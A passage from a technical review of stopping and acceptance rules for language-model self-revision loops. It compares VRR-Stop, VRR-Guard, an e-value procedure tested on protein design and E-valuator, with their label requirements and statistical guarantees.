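| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K, mismatched | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 79.8% | 15.0% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
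| Qwen2.5-7B, BFCL | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

With normal prompts, five forced revisions did best. The damage rate was only 2%, so there was little reason to stop. VRR-Stop finished 3 percentage points behind, or 6 problems out of 200. Across the seven settings, VRR-Stop beat the unrevised first draft in two, tied in two and lost in three.

The worst loss came with Llama-3-8B, whose critic had a J of 0.03. The critic rejected 61% of right drafts, but the label-free estimate was 8%. Suppose it approved a right draft three times out of eight. The true rates keep b at 80%, so the loop stops, but the estimated rates lower b to about 0.2%, so the loop revises. Revision spoiled 94% of right drafts. The paper's discussion says that this error inflates b, but its own formula gives the opposite. A larger sample made the estimate worse, since the estimate from 120 drafts had been 27%.

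The rule scored 80.3% with the same critic when it used the true rates, so the poor estimate caused the collapse. A developer can avoid this by estimating the rates from the critic's verdicts on drafts already labelled right or wrong.

VRR-Guard never scored more than 2 points below no revision. With Llama, most of its benefit came from the margin, and keeping the draft with the most approvals without requiring a margin scored 45 points lower. The results slightly overstate how well VRR-Guard works, because Wu and colleagues chose the five-vote margin by replaying these same seven settings. VRR-Guard also saves no computation, since it keeps producing new drafts until the round limit.

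Keeping the highest-scoring draft can work even when the critic's scores are poor guides to when to stop. *RubricRefine* (2026) found that its critic improved results with one model despite badly calibrated scores. Choosing between drafts only requires the critic to score the better one higher, while stopping at a given score requires that score to mean the same thing on every task.

Both rules assume that conditions stay much the same during a run. In another test, a length limit cut the generator's first drafts short, and two revisions raised accuracy from 45% to 87%. The researchers then corrupted the prompt from the third round onward, and accuracy fell to 12% by the sixth. VRR-Stop ended at 69.3% because it relied on rates measured in the first round, which did not reflect the later corruption.

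All the generators in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the stress tests forced high damage rates. The experiments show that fixed schedules can fail badly, but not how often they would with current models and accurate prompts.

### When the score itself is reliable

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) studied a much easier case. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini revised programs for speed and memory use, executed tests scored each version, and the loop kept the best one so far. Keeping the best version makes the damage rate zero, so r/(r + d) equals 1 and cost is the only reason to stop.

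They show that if the gain from revision shrinks as the score rises, the best rule is to stop once the score reaches a threshold that is the same in every round. They fitted the threshold on 50 tasks and tested it on 50 others. It gave a better balance of quality and cost than any fixed schedule of one to six revisions, for all three models and all four weightings of quality against cost. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds. The tests that guided the loop also measured its success, so the result does not carry over to a critic that can be wrong.

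### Limiting wrong acceptances

VRR-Stop is designed to produce the best final draft. The procedure from Hegazy and colleagues instead limits how many accepted outputs are wrong, which matters more when a wrong output has serious consequences and the loop can return nothing. This procedure needs a log of past runs with the critic's score and a reference label for every round.

For each new draft, the procedure computes an evidence value, or e-value, which works like the payoff of a bet. Suppose the log contains 99 wrong drafts from the same round. The procedure shuffles the new draft's score in with theirs, and a bettor who can't see which score is new spreads $1 over the 100 positions. Money on the new draft's position pays $100 per dollar, and the bettor loses the rest.

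The bettor puts more money on scores that are more typical of right drafts. If the new draft is wrong, its score is one more score from a wrong draft, so no betting strategy can pay more than $1 on average. The chance of a payoff of $20 or more is then at most 1 in 20. If the bettor puts 30 cents on the new draft's score, the payoff is $30, which is good evidence that the draft is right.

The procedure allows the generator to adapt to the critic in any way during a run, because the logged runs contain the same adaptation. For example, it compares a draft from round 20 with wrong drafts that had also been through 19 rounds of feedback.

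Each round could produce a false acceptance, so the rounds share one error budget. If 30 rounds share a 10% budget equally, the first acceptance needs a payoff of 300, which is impossible with fewer than 300 positions. The procedure therefore uses a second batch of labelled runs to find how far it can relax this requirement while keeping the error within the target. The protein experiment below allowed at most a twentyfold relaxation, which would reduce 300 to 15.

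A single yes-or-no verdict provides little evidence on this scale. With a large log, one approval from the strict critic gives a value of about t/f, or 1.8. The method is better suited to numeric scores or counts of repeated verdicts.

Hegazy and colleagues first simulated a critic that gradually moved its reward from the right answer to a neighbouring wrong one. With a 10% target, the error averaged 8.2%. They then tested the procedure on protein design. In each of 30 rounds, a generator proposed protein structures, and ESMFold, a fast structure-prediction program, helped score them. AlphaFold 3, which is slower and more accurate, provided the reference labels. They had 300 labelled runs for each of two generators. For each run they held out, they used 199 others to compute the evidence and the remaining 100 to set the relaxation.

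The share of wrong designs rose with the target, as it should, and allowing ten accepted designs instead of one hardly changed that share. Higher targets also returned more designs. However, the 300 runs came from only ten protein tasks with 30 variations each, so every held-out run had 29 other variations of its task in the data. The experiment therefore does not show how the procedure handles a new kind of task. It also does not compare the procedure with a simpler rule, such as a score threshold chosen on the same logs.

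### What each guarantee covers

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses similar statistics to control the opposite error. It abandons runs that look likely to fail and limits the share of successful runs it abandons by mistake. On one dataset, it kept up to 90% of an agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

| Method | Labels from earlier runs | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| VRR-Stop | Up to 300 before-and-after pairs | The chance of continuing when it should stop, or the reverse, if the estimates are precise enough |
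| VRR-Guard | A few, to detect a weak critic | The chance of replacing a right draft with a wrong one |
| Hegazy and colleagues | Hundreds of runs with every round labelled | The average share of wrong outputs among those accepted |
| Sadhuka and colleagues | At least 59 successful runs, for a 5% limit with 95% confidence | The share of successful runs it abandons |

The guarantee for VRR-Stop applies only when the estimated gain is clearly above or below zero, and the experiments used the estimate without checking this. The guarantee for VRR-Guard assumes that repeated verdicts are independent. Under that assumption, the chance of a bad replacement over five rounds was at most 3%, even with the Llama critic.

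The guarantee from Hegazy and colleagues averages over all runs, and a run that accepts nothing counts as error-free. If the procedure has a 10% target and accepts one output in half its runs and none in the rest, up to 20% of the accepted outputs could be wrong. A report should therefore give the share of runs that accepted something.

### Why a new configuration needs new labels

The rates can change greatly when one part of the loop changes. Wu and colleagues used the same Qwen2.5-3B model in their normal and mismatched settings, but the threshold for revising fell from 95% to 29%. A developer who kept the old threshold would revise first drafts with five approvals out of eight, which would cut their chance of being right from 75% to about 24%. Wu and colleagues advise against reusing the estimates with a new model family, critic or revision prompt. Hegazy and colleagues also assume that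 new runs come from the same process as the logged ones, and they collected a separate log for each protein generator.

The protein logs needed 9,000 AlphaFold 3 predictions per generator, which is feasible for a program but not for human experts. Estimating the repair and damage rates takes far fewer labels. A developer can force one revision on 200 tasks from the development set and score the drafts before and after. If 140 first drafts are right and 60 are wrong, a repair rate near 40% would be uncertain by about 12 points either way and a damage rate near 5% by about 4. That is precise enough to distinguish a loop that should nearly always revise from one that should nearly always stop.
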